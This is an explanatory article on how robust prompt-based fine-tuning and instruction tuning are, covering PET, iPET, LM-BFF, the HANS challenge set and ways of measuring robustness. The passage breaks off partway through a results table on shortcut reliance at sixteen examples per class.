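# Robustness of Prompt-Based Fine-Tuning and Instruction Tuning

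## What are prompt-based fine-tuning and instruction tuning, and what counts as robust?

Prompt-based fine-tuning and instruction tuning are two ways to further train a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. In both, developers write each training example as text for the model to complete, much like a user's request, and adjust the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) until its completions are correct. Prompt-based fine-tuning covers a single task, while instruction tuning covers many together, in the hope that the model will also handle tasks it wasn't trained on.

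Both methods combine prompting with training, so their robustness is hard to predict. Prompting a model without changing its weights sometimes avoids mistakes that ordinary fine-tuning reliably produces. Training with prompts could preserve that advantage or remove it. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments between 2020 and 2023 on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Those models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the findings need to be read alongside newer ones.

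### One sentence pair, four routes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis "The scientist resigned". The managers resigned, but the scientist may or may not have, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis even though it contains the hypothesis word for word.

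Most early work used masked language models such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa. During pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The last layer, called the language-model head, turns the model's internal state at a hidden word's position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

**A classifier head** replaces that last layer. The developer joins the premise and hypothesis into one input with a special marker at the front, then feeds the model's internal vector for that marker into a new output layer with one output per label. In BERT-base the vector has 768 entries, so the simplest such layer has 2,307 weights (768 for each of three labels, plus three offsets), all starting from random values. Training on labelled pairs changes both these weights and the model's existing ones. The predicted label is the one with the highest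 output. This method cannot be used zero-shot because the new layer's outputs are meaningless before training.

**A zero-shot prompt** keeps the language-model head, needs no labelled examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A template, the fixed text around the input, turns the sentence pair into a sentence with a gap: "The managers near the scientist resigned? ____, the scientist resigned." A verbalizer maps each label to a word that could fill the gap, here "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. The prediction is the label whose word is the most probable of the three. If "Yes" gets 6%, "No" 3% and "Maybe" 1%, the prediction is entailment, which is wrong in this example. The other 90% of the probability, spread over the rest of the vocabulary, is ignored.

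**In-context examples** also leave the model's weights unchanged. The experimenter adds a few solved pairs to the prompt, usually for a model that generates text from left to right, and reads the label from the next word after the prompt. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used five solved examples and an instruction that ended in a choice of one-word answers. For the open models, they took the answer word with the highest probability.

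**Prompt-based fine-tuning** trains the model using the template and verbalizer of the zero-shot prompt. When a training pair is labelled "neutral", training raises the probability of "Maybe" at the gap relative to the other two label words. Training updates the pretrained weights, including those of the language-model head, but adds no new layer, and the label still comes from the model's prediction at the gap. Pattern-exploiting training (PET) and LM-BFF are the founding methods. Because the model makes usable guesses before any training, it needs little training data. Experimenters state the amount as K, the number of labelled examples per class, and Utama and colleagues varied K from 16 to 512.

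Comparing prompt-based fine-tuning with the zero-shot prompt shows the effect of training when the wording stays the same. Comparing it with a model that has a classifier head shows what the prompt contributes when both models train on the same data.

Instruction tuning is the many-task version of prompt-based fine-tuning, and FLAN and T0 are early examples. Developers gather many datasets, phrase each one's task as a natural-language instruction, and train a single model on all of them. Training changes the model's weights, and the model produces the label as a word or phrase. A user might then give the pair about the managers to a model that never trained on NLI, with an instruction such as "Does the first sentence imply the second?"

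The two methods can also be combined. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) presents ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, a masked language model that was instruction-tuned on the FLAN data and classifies through its language-model head. After further fine-tuning on single tasks, it matched or beat classifier heads on a wide range of standard benchmarks. This result only measures benchmark accuracy, and two models with the same benchmark accuracy can fail very differently elsewhere.

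Most models that people prompt in 2026 have already been instruction-tuned, so their "zero-shot" scores reflect that training. The fair counterpart to the models prompted without fine-tuning in 2021 is a base model, which has only been pretrained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis include two, the base versions of OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

### Four kinds of test

"Robust" covers at least four different things in this literature.

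A challenge set is a test set designed so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. The pair about the managers comes from an NLI challenge set. PAWS, a challenge set for paraphrase, contains questions such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" next to the same question with the two names swapped, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words.

Testing a model on a different dataset for the same task is a gentler test, because the examples aren't designed to fool it. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, 2022) trained models on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of NLI pairs from several genres, and tested them on SNLI, an older crowdsourced collection, and MedNLI, which contains clinical text. Test data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and all other test data are out-of-distribution.

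To make an adversarial edit, an attacker takes an input that the model gets right and swaps in synonyms or misspellings until the model's answer changes. The edits must not change the correct answer. Replacing "resigned" with "quit" in the premise about the managers would be a legitimate edit, because it doesn't make the scientist's position any clearer.

That condition matters because some experiments deliberately violate it by editing the input, and in those tests steady accuracy is a bad sign. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from NLI pairs, an edit that earlier work had found often leaves people unable to label them. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to shortcuts that survive the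 deletion on MNLI.

The last kind of test keeps the input fixed and rewords the template or instruction around it. Utama and colleagues, for example, repeated their MNLI experiment with three other templates. The test applies only to models that use a prompt, because a classifier head has no wording to vary.

These tests may disagree. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and adversarial perturbations, at best weakly predicted robustness to newly collected photographs. Text may behave differently, but a good score on one kind of test is still weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

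### HANS, and why 50% can mean several things

The challenge set that matters most here is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it to detect three shortcuts, each of which leads to the answer "entailment":

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors".
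- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on the managers and the scientist.
- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept".

The heuristics are nested, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap. The broader sets exclude the narrower cases to keep the categories separate.

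Training data can encourage a model to learn these heuristics. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

For each heuristic, the dataset has five sentence patterns where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each pattern. Half of the 30,000 pairs support the heuristics (correct label "entailment") and half oppose them (correct label "non-entailment").

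MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, because "contradiction" and "neutral" are hard to tell apart for many HANS pairs. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable of the three labels and counted either "contradiction" or "neutral" as "non-entailment". Utama and colleagues added up the probabilities of those two labels. Suppose a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. The top label is "entailment", but adding the other two gives "non-entailment" 60%. In 2019 the choice of method hardly mattered, since the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. It could matter more for a zero-shot prompt if the probabilities are more evenly spread.

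Chance on HANS is 50%, and quite different behaviours arrive there:

| Strategy | Supporting half | Opposing half | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Uniform guess among three labels | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |

A model that answers "entailment" a fraction p of the time, regardless of the input, scores p on the supporting half and 1 − p on the opposing half, so its average is always one half. A total near 50% is therefore consistent with both complete reliance on word overlap and blind guessing, and only the scores for the two halves can distinguish them.

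BERT's results in 2019 left little doubt that it relied on the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with a classifier head on MNLI, where it reached 84% on the ordinary test set. On the half of HANS where the heuristics give the right answer, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent. On the half where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The average of all six scores is about 55%. BERT got 6% right on sentences like the earlier example about the managers and the scientist, and none right when the subject and object were swapped.

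People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but they don't fail in this lopsided way. Crowdworkers averaged 76% (75% on the supporting half and 77% on the opposing half), and three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT was capable of the task. When 30,000 HANS-style pairs were added to the training data, its accuracy rose to roughly 100% in every category. Some of this gain probably came from learning the specific patterns, because BERT reached only 39% on the managers-and-scientist pattern when that pattern was left out of the extra data. The experiment still suggests that the training data is a large part of the problem, so it is worth asking whether a different way of training on the same data would help.

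The weakness found in 2019 persists, at least in the same model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT-base on MNLI again and measured 52.4% on HANS, averaged over three runs. RoBERTa-base, which has the same general design but heavier pretraining, reached 74.5%. HANS scores therefore depend partly on the pretrained model, so a fair comparison of training methods must use the same one.

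### Three ways to measure it

Absolute accuracy is the plain score on the harder test. Relative drop is the share of in-distribution accuracy that a model loses on the way there. Effective robustness is the accuracy on the harder test compared with that of other models that have the same in-distribution accuracy. An invented example shows how the three can part company:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
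| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 72% | 68% |
| Relative drop | 20% | 15% |
| Typical out-of-distribution accuracy of ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Effective robustness | +2 points | +8 points |

Model A has higher absolute accuracy, but model B has a smaller relative drop and higher effective robustness. A is the better choice for deployment on the harder data, while B is more informative about which training method resists the shift.

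Relative drop is the easiest of these measures to misread because it ignores chance. BERT falls from 84% on MNLI to about 55% on HANS, a relative drop of 35%. This understates the loss, since a constant answer scores 50% on HANS. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract the chance level c from both scores before calculating the percentage that remains, 100 × (perturbed score − c) / (clean score − c). On a three-label task, a model that falls from 80% to 50% keeps 36% of its above-chance accuracy, whereas the simple ratio of the two scores would give 62.5%.

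Even the corrected figure depends on the scoring method. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance when scored on raw accuracy, and 49% after the authors removed its constant preference for one label.

Effective robustness comes from Taori and colleagues. They plot many ordinary models by their accuracy on the standard test and on the shifted test, and fit a line β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

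ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

The fit uses a logit scale, which converts an accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), because the points fall closer to a straight line on that scale. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the method to language, fitting the line to fully fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues compare training methods more directly. They train models with each method on data subsets of different sizes, interpolate between the results, and compare out-of-distribution accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy.

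The reasoning is that better models tend to do better on every test, so a gain on the harder test may only reflect higher general accuracy. However, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) warns alongside its definition that a model with high effective robustness can still have low absolute accuracy.

The result also depends on where the line lies. If ordinary models with 80% in-distribution accuracy typically scored 67% on the harder test in the example above, instead of 60%, model B's effective robustness would shrink to +1 and model A would rank higher on that measure too. The choice of in-distribution test matters as well. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original measure relies on a single in-distribution test set. That works well enough when every model was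 trained on MNLI. But a zero-shot model has no training set for the task, and an instruction-tuned model may have dozens, possibly including NLI data. For these models, the choice of reference test is a judgement call that can change the ranking.

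## How do pattern-exploiting training and LM-BFF train a model through a prompt?

Pattern-exploiting training (PET) and LM-BFF use the same training step, which raises the score of the correct label word at the gap in the prompt. PET also uses several templates, a large amount of unlabelled text and a second round of training. LM-BFF ("better few-shot fine-tuning of language models") needs no unlabelled text. It searches for a good prompt automatically and adds solved examples to the input.

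### One training step, with numbers

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) introduces LM-BFF with the film review "No reason to watch it." The template adds "It was ____." to the review, and the verbalizer maps the positive label to "great" and the negative label to "terrible".

At the gap, the language-model head gives every word in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Suppose that before training "great" gets 2.0, "terrible" 1.0 and "boring" 3.0 (all three numbers are invented). A softmax turns the logits of the label words into probabilities that add up to one:

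q(label | review) = exp(logit of that label's word) / sum of exp(logit) over the label words

Since e^2.0 ≈ 7.39 and e^1.0 ≈ 2.72, "great" gets 73% and "terrible" gets 27%. The model therefore classifies a bad review as positive. "Boring" has the highest logit of the three but has no effect because it isn't a label word.

The loss is the cross-entropy, here the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is −ln 0.269 ≈ 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which gives 0.73 − 0 = +0.73 for "great" and 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for "terrible". Training moves each logit against its slope, so "great" goes down and "terrible" goes up. If one step moved each logit by half its slope, the logits would become 1.63 and 1.37, the probability of "terrible" would rise to 43% and the loss would fall to 0.84. A second such step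 would raise "terrible" to 57% and make the prediction correct.

Real training can change a review's logits only by changing the model's weights, which also produce the logits for every other review.

A classifier head uses the same arithmetic, with its own outputs in place of the label words. For two labels on RoBERTa-large, the head has 2,048 new weights, which Gao and colleagues consider hard to learn from, say, 32 examples.

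### PET: many templates, then a classifier

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) presents PET, which is designed for cases where labels are scarce but unlabelled text is plentiful. With so few labels, a developer can't tell which template works best, and the choice matters. After fine-tuning on 10 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings, accuracy was 39.6% with the worst template and 52.4% with the best. PET therefore uses all the templates instead of choosing one.

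The developer first writes several template-verbalizer pairs. For Yelp, Schick and Schütze wrote four templates, such as "All in all, it was ____." after the review, with five label words ranging from "terrible" to "great". For MNLI, they combined two templates with two verbalizers to get four pairs.

Each pair gets its own copy of the pretrained model, which then goes through the training step above. Schick and Schütze trained three copies per pair because results vary between runs, so MNLI required twelve models. A model trained on ten examples may also forget much of what it learned in pretraining. To prevent this, PET adds a second term to the loss:

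L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_MLM

L_CE is the cross-entropy from the worked example. L_MLM is the ordinary pretraining loss for predicting hidden words, computed on unlabelled texts inside the same template, excluding the gap for the label. Schick and Schütze set α to 0.0001 because L_MLM is a few orders of magnitude larger than L_CE early in training. Adding L_MLM helped a lot with 10 labelled examples. With more examples it mattered less and sometimes reduced accuracy, although it consistently helped on MNLI.

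The trained models then label 10,000 unlabelled texts per class. PET averages their logits, weighting each template-verbalizer pair by its accuracy on the training examples before any fine-tuning. (Equal weights worked about as well.) To make the probabilities less extreme, it divides the averages by a "temperature" of 2 before applying the softmax. Suppose one model with weight 0.8 gives "great" a logit of 0.5 and "terrible" 2.5, while another with weight 0.6 gives them 1.5 and 1.0. The weighted averages are 0.93 and 1.86. An ordinary softmax would make the review 72% negative, and the temperature lowers this to 61%. The text enters the new training set with a soft label of 61% negative and 39% positive, instead of a single "negative" label.

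In the last step, called distillation, another copy of the pretrained model learns to reproduce the prompted models' soft labels. **This final model has an ordinary classifier head.** It takes the input without a template and predicts a label directly instead of a word. The robustness of full PET is therefore weak evidence about the effect of keeping the language-model head.

In later robustness studies, "PET" can also mean the ensemble of prompted models without the final classifier, so a score for "PET" under adversarial edits may be for the ensemble or for the distilled classifier. The two are close on ordinary accuracy. With 10 labelled examples and RoBERTa-large, distillation added between 0.5 and 1.2 points on each of four tasks. A follow-up by Schick and Schütze (2020), *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, used the masked model ALBERT and tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding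 tasks. There the ensemble scored higher, averaging 68.0 on three tasks compared with 66.6 for the distilled classifier.

### iPET: letting the models teach each other

In basic PET, the prompted models do not learn from one another, and a weak template can put many wrong labels into the final training set. The iterated version, iPET, trains several generations of prompted models before distillation.

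For each model, iPET picks a random quarter of the other models and has them label some of the unlabelled text. It favours examples on which they are confident, since those labels are more likely to be right, and keeps the original balance of classes. The model's next generation trains on the original examples plus these new ones. The training set grows fivefold each generation until every model has trained on at least 1,000 examples, so a set of 10 labelled examples grows to 50, 250 and then 1,250. When Schick and Schütze skipped the middle generations on two tasks, accuracy fell. They suspect that labelling too many examples too early puts too many wrong labels in the training data.

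iPET can even start with no labels at all, using untrained models to label the first examples. On MNLI this reached 53.6%, compared with an average of 39.1% for the zero-shot prompts.

### LM-BFF: searching for the prompt

Gao and colleagues kept the training step but did not use unlabelled data. They trained on K labelled examples per class and held out another K per class as a development set for choosing settings. K was 16 in most experiments.

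The choice of verbalizer words strongly affects accuracy at this scale. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, fine-tuning with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative gave 92.7% accuracy. Swapping the two words reduced accuracy to 83.2%, still slightly above the classifier head's 81.4%.

To choose label words automatically, LM-BFF starts from a fixed template and takes, for each class, the 100 or so words to which the model assigns the highest probability at the gap, before fine-tuning, across that class's training examples. It tries combinations of these words and keeps the 100 that classify the training examples best without fine-tuning. It then fine-tunes a model with each combination and selects the one that performs best on the development set.

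Template search starts from fixed label words and uses T5, a model pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. T5 receives a training example followed by its label word, with a blank on each side of that word, as in "No reason to watch it. <blank> terrible <blank>". The text that T5 writes into the blanks becomes the template. Because one template has to suit every example, the search looks for the wording with the highest total log-probability under T5 across the training set. A beam search, which extends many partial candidates in parallel, produces a large and varied set of templates. LM-BFF fine-tunes a model with each candidate and again chooses by performance on the development set. For SST-2, the search found "A ____ one." and "All in all ____."

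The automatic templates generally did as well as the handwritten ones or better, but the automatic label words were less reliable. On SNLI, the search returned "Alright", "Watch" and "Except" for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Searched label words scored 75.6% on this task, compared with 77.2% for the hand-picked "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". The main LM-BFF results therefore combine searched templates with hand-picked label words.

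Finally, LM-BFF appends demonstrations to the input. These are solved training examples, one from each class, such as "Loved every minute. It was great. Two wasted hours. It was terrible." This resembles in-context learning, but LM-BFF also updates the model's weights. It draws the demonstrations from the half of each class that SBERT, a separate sentence-comparison model, rates most similar to the input. At test time, it averages its predictions over 16 sets of demonstrations. SBERT had been trained on SNLI and MNLI, which could undermine the claim that LM-BFF needs only a few examples, so Gao and colleagues also selected demonstrations with plain RoBERTa. Accuracy on SNLI was almost the same (79.5% with RoBERTa and 79.7% with SBERT).

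### How large are the gains?

The table gives accuracy for PET and a classifier head, both on RoBERTa-large. AG's News and Yahoo are topic-classification tasks. The sizes are total numbers of examples, not examples per class (K), so 100 examples on MNLI means about 33 per class.

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Classifier head | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
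| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 10 | iPET | 57.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 43.2 |
| 100 | Classifier head | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 100 | iPET | 62.9 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| 1,000 | Classifier head | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With 10 examples, the classifier head performs at chance. With 1,000, the gap between it and PET has nearly closed on the review and topic tasks but is still 12 points on MNLI. Not all of the gap comes from the prompt, since PET also uses unlabelled text and many models. Schick and Schütze tested the effect of unlabelled text by pretraining RoBERTa further on Yelp text before adding the classifier head. This improved the results, but they were still clearly worse than PET's.

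The SuperGLUE experiments brought PET wider attention because they compared it with GPT-3, then the best-known large language model. ALBERT, with 223 million parameters, averaged 74.0 on the test sets when trained with PET on 32 labelled examples per task, and 75.4 with iPET. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 32 examples in its prompt, averaged 71.8. The best model trained on the full datasets scored 89.3, well above all three few-shot results.

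LM-BFF allows a cleaner comparison with a classifier head, because both sides have the same labelled data and no unlabelled text. These are averages over five samples of training data with RoBERTa-large and K = 16:

| Method | SST-2 | SNLI | MNLI | RTE | TREC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 83.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| Classifier head | 81.4 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 88.8 | 33.9 |
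| Prompt-based fine-tuning, handwritten prompt | 92.7 | 77.2 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 84.8 | 9.3 |
| Searched template plus demonstrations | 93.0 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 21.8 |
| Classifier head, full training set | 95.0 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 80.9 | 97.4 | 62.6 |

RTE is a small two-label NLI dataset. In TREC, the task is to classify questions by type, and in CoLA it is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA scores are correlations, not percentages. The handwritten prompt alone accounts for most of the improvement on the three NLI tasks. Gao and colleagues report that the full method beats a classifier head by an average of 11 points across all the tasks they tested. CoLA is the clear exception, and they suggest this is because ungrammatical inputs are unlike the text the language model learned from.

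The benefit also depends on the pretrained model. With BERT-large instead of RoBERTa-large, the handwritten prompt raised SNLI accuracy from 51.4% to 59.2%, a much smaller gain than the 29 points above, and it lowered performance on MRPC, a paraphrase task. The gap also shrinks with more labels. On SNLI, LM-BFF and the classifier head performed about equally at around K = 256.

All these scores are in-distribution. On MNLI with K = 16, the prompted model is already more than 20 points ahead, so comparing robustness fairly at the same K requires a measure such as effective robustness.

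### What a prompt is worth in labelled examples

To isolate the effect of the prompt, Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, left out PET's ensemble, unlabelled data and distillation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with either one prompt or a classifier head, on training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

Le Scao and Rush measure the horizontal distance between the two models' learning curves. To take an invented example, if the prompted model reached 70% accuracy with 500 examples and the classifier head needed 1,500, the prompt would be worth 1,000 examples at that accuracy. They average this distance over the range of accuracies both curves cover.

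| Task | Value of the prompt, in labelled examples |
|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 752 ± 46 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 384 ± 378 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 288 ± 242 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 |
| WSC (pronoun reference) | 281 ± 137 |
| CB (three-label NLI) | 90 ± 2 |
| WiC (word meaning in context) | −424 ± 74 |

The MNLI figure is small relative to the full training set of 392,702 examples. Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large number of examples, and Le Scao and Rush note that the performance benefit is smaller on large datasets. The uncertainties for COPA and MultiRC are almost as large as the estimates, and the prompt hurt performance on WiC.

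A control experiment replaced the label words with random first names, so that the verbalizer carried no meaning before training. On MNLI, the prompt with names had an advantage over a classifier head equivalent to 3,355 training examples. Proper label words added only about 150 to that, with an uncertainty of 252, so most of the MNLI advantage didn't depend on sensible label words over the range of sizes tested. On RTE, the prompt with names did worse than the classifier head, and meaningful label words were worth about 400 examples compared with the names. It is hard to explain both results with a single account of why prompts help.

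### Were these experiments really few-shot?

Le Scao and Rush set aside between 50 and 500 extra labelled examples per SuperGLUE task for development, even when the model trained on only 10. This was common practice, but Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected to it in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They argued that if a researcher uses hundreds of labelled examples to choose the prompt, the learning rate or when to stop training, the method has learned from those examples too. They call this "tuned" few-shot learning, as opposed to "true" few-shot learning, in which every choice must be based only on the small training set.

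Most of their experiments tested prompts for GPT models without changing the models' weights. They chose prompts by cross-validation (training on part of the few examples and testing on the rest) and by a related criterion, minimum description length. On a benchmark of factual questions, the chosen prompts closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

Perez and colleagues tested fine-tuning directly with ADAPET, a successor to PET that led the few-shot results on SuperGLUE at the time. They varied two settings, the stopping point and the share of words hidden during training. With the best settings, chosen on validation data, ADAPET averaged 77.2. With settings chosen from the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the criterion. This was no better than picking settings at random (73.9) and below the published scores of PET (74.1) and iPET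 (76.8). The gap to PET is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of two to three points across training sets, but the loss of about four points from choosing settings using only the training examples is harder to dismiss.

LM-BFF falls in between. Its development set is no larger than its training set, but if validation examples count toward the total, as Perez and colleagues argue they should, K = 16 means 32 examples per class. Gao and colleagues compared prompt-based fine-tuning with a classifier head, using either no development set or one ten times the size of the training set. On SNLI, prompt-based fine-tuning scored 75.3% with no development set and 79.7% with the large one, while the classifier head stayed near 50%. On MRPC, the classifier head led 77.8 to 70.2 without a development set, but prompt-based fine-tuning led 80.9 to 79.6 with the large one. The advantage on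 NLI therefore doesn't come from tuning on development data, but some of the smaller advantages elsewhere might.

PET's original experiments used no task-specific development sets, which Gao and colleagues compared to "shooting in the dark". Schick and Schütze chose α using 100 labelled Yelp examples and reused that value for every task. Perez and colleagues put settings borrowed from other datasets in a separate category, so this approach also does not meet their strict standard.

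Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET does not require finding the best prompt. They wrote 23 templates for each of Yelp, AG's News and Yahoo and trained RoBERTa-base on 10 or 100 examples, with no development set. They treated a run as failed and restarted it if the model got less than half of its own training examples right or gave every input the same label. PET with all 23 templates consistently beat even the best single template, and PET with four templates came very close to the full set. Adding nonsense templates barely lowered its accuracy. They also ran PET on RAFT, a collection of 11 tasks from real applications with no public development or test labels. It beat all earlier systems there and came close to non-expert humans on seven tasks.

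The reply is convincing for PET, but the original criticism still applies to methods that pick a single prompt or depend on tuned settings. None of the three datasets in the controlled experiments is an NLI dataset, so the reply also leaves a gap on inference shortcuts.

### Where the approach stands in 2025 and 2026

PET and LM-BFF were developed for masked models, and early results with decoder models, which process text from left to right, were discouraging. In the SuperGLUE follow-up, Schick and Schütze tried PET on GPT-2 medium, a decoder with 345 million parameters. GPT-2 averaged 52.0 on three tasks, compared with 63.7 for RoBERTa-large and 71.8 for ALBERT. The cause of its lower score was never clear, because a decoder can only use templates with the gap at the end and GPT-2 also had different pretraining data.

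Developers now fine-tune decoders on prompts by default, using models far larger than GPT-2. A typical training example is an instruction and an input followed by the desired answer. This keeps the central idea of prompt-based fine-tuning but drops most of its other components, including the ensembles and the search for label words. The loss usually covers the whole vocabulary instead of only the label words, so in the worked example training would also lower the probability of "boring".

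Researchers still train masked models through prompts. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, from 2025, follows the same principle as PET's prompted models, but its instruction tuning makes few-shot results harder to interpret. A model that was trained on NLI data during instruction tuning isn't learning the task from 16 examples per class alone.

The case for training on a handful of examples has also weakened since 2020. Schick and Schütze pointed out that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), while 32 examples from MultiRC needed more than 10,000. Current models accept much longer inputs, so a developer with 32 labelled examples can often put them all in the prompt instead of training the model.

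## Does few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning bring back shortcuts in natural language inference?

Few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning does bring back shortcuts in the models of 2021. With a zero-shot prompt, RoBERTa-large can partly distinguish the entailed examples in HANS from the non-entailed ones, but it loses most of that ability after prompt-based fine-tuning on about 1,500 MNLI examples. Larger models and much larger training sets can reverse the loss, so prompt-based fine-tuning doesn't always cause it. However, in a 2026 experiment, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters misjudged more than half of the cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

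### What happens to HANS as the training set grows

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large using a prompt on MNLI, SNLI and QQP. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They drew five random training samples at each of six sizes, from K = 16 to K = 512, and took the median score.

The challenge sets are HANS for MNLI, PAWS for QQP, and the Scramble Test for SNLI. The Scramble Test contains comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". The hypothesis either repeats the premise (entailment) or swaps the woman and the man (contradiction).

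| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, K = 512 | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Classifier head, K = 512 | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training raised every in-distribution score and lowered every challenge score. As K grew, accuracy on HANS rose on the half where the heuristics give the right answer and fell on the half where they give the wrong one. The lexical overlap cases changed most, with accuracy reaching 100% in the first half and median accuracy dropping below 10% in the second.

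The model with a classifier head ended up with nearly the same accuracy on HANS as the prompted model. As the number of training examples grew, it went straight from guessing at random on HANS to answering "entailment" for almost every pair. At K = 512, the prompted model was 2.2 points ahead on HANS but also 2.9 points ahead on MNLI, so its small advantage on HANS may only reflect higher general accuracy.

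The wording of the prompt made little difference. Three other templates, with searched label words such as "Fine", "Plus" and "Otherwise", gave HANS scores of 61.3 to 62.0 zero-shot and 52.7 to 56.0 after training. The choice of model mattered more. RoBERTa-base scored 58.1 on HANS zero-shot, BERT-base 55.9 and BERT-large 55.4, and all three fell to about 50 at K = 512. Their scores started lower than RoBERTa-large's, so they had much less room to fall.

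The PAWS column is hard to interpret because F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and Utama and colleagues don't specify which class. On QQP it is usually the "duplicate" class, but that doesn't fit here. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) report accuracies which imply that about 28% of the PAWS pairs are duplicates. A model that labeled every pair a duplicate would then have an F1 of 44 on that class, well above the 29.6 in the table. A model would have to miss many real duplicates to score 29.6, and one that relies on word overlap wouldn't miss them. The drop is therefore consistent with reliance on word overlap only if the F1 refers to the "non-duplicate" class or averages the two classes. Either way, its size isn't comparable to that of the drop on HANS.

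### Sixteen examples per class may be enough

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested the same model at K = 16, using LM-BFF's code and the "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" prompt. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training data | Heuristic | Supporting cases | Opposing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0 | 9.3 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6 | 3.9 |
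| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4 | 8.9 |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8 | 57.0 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9 | 20.6 |
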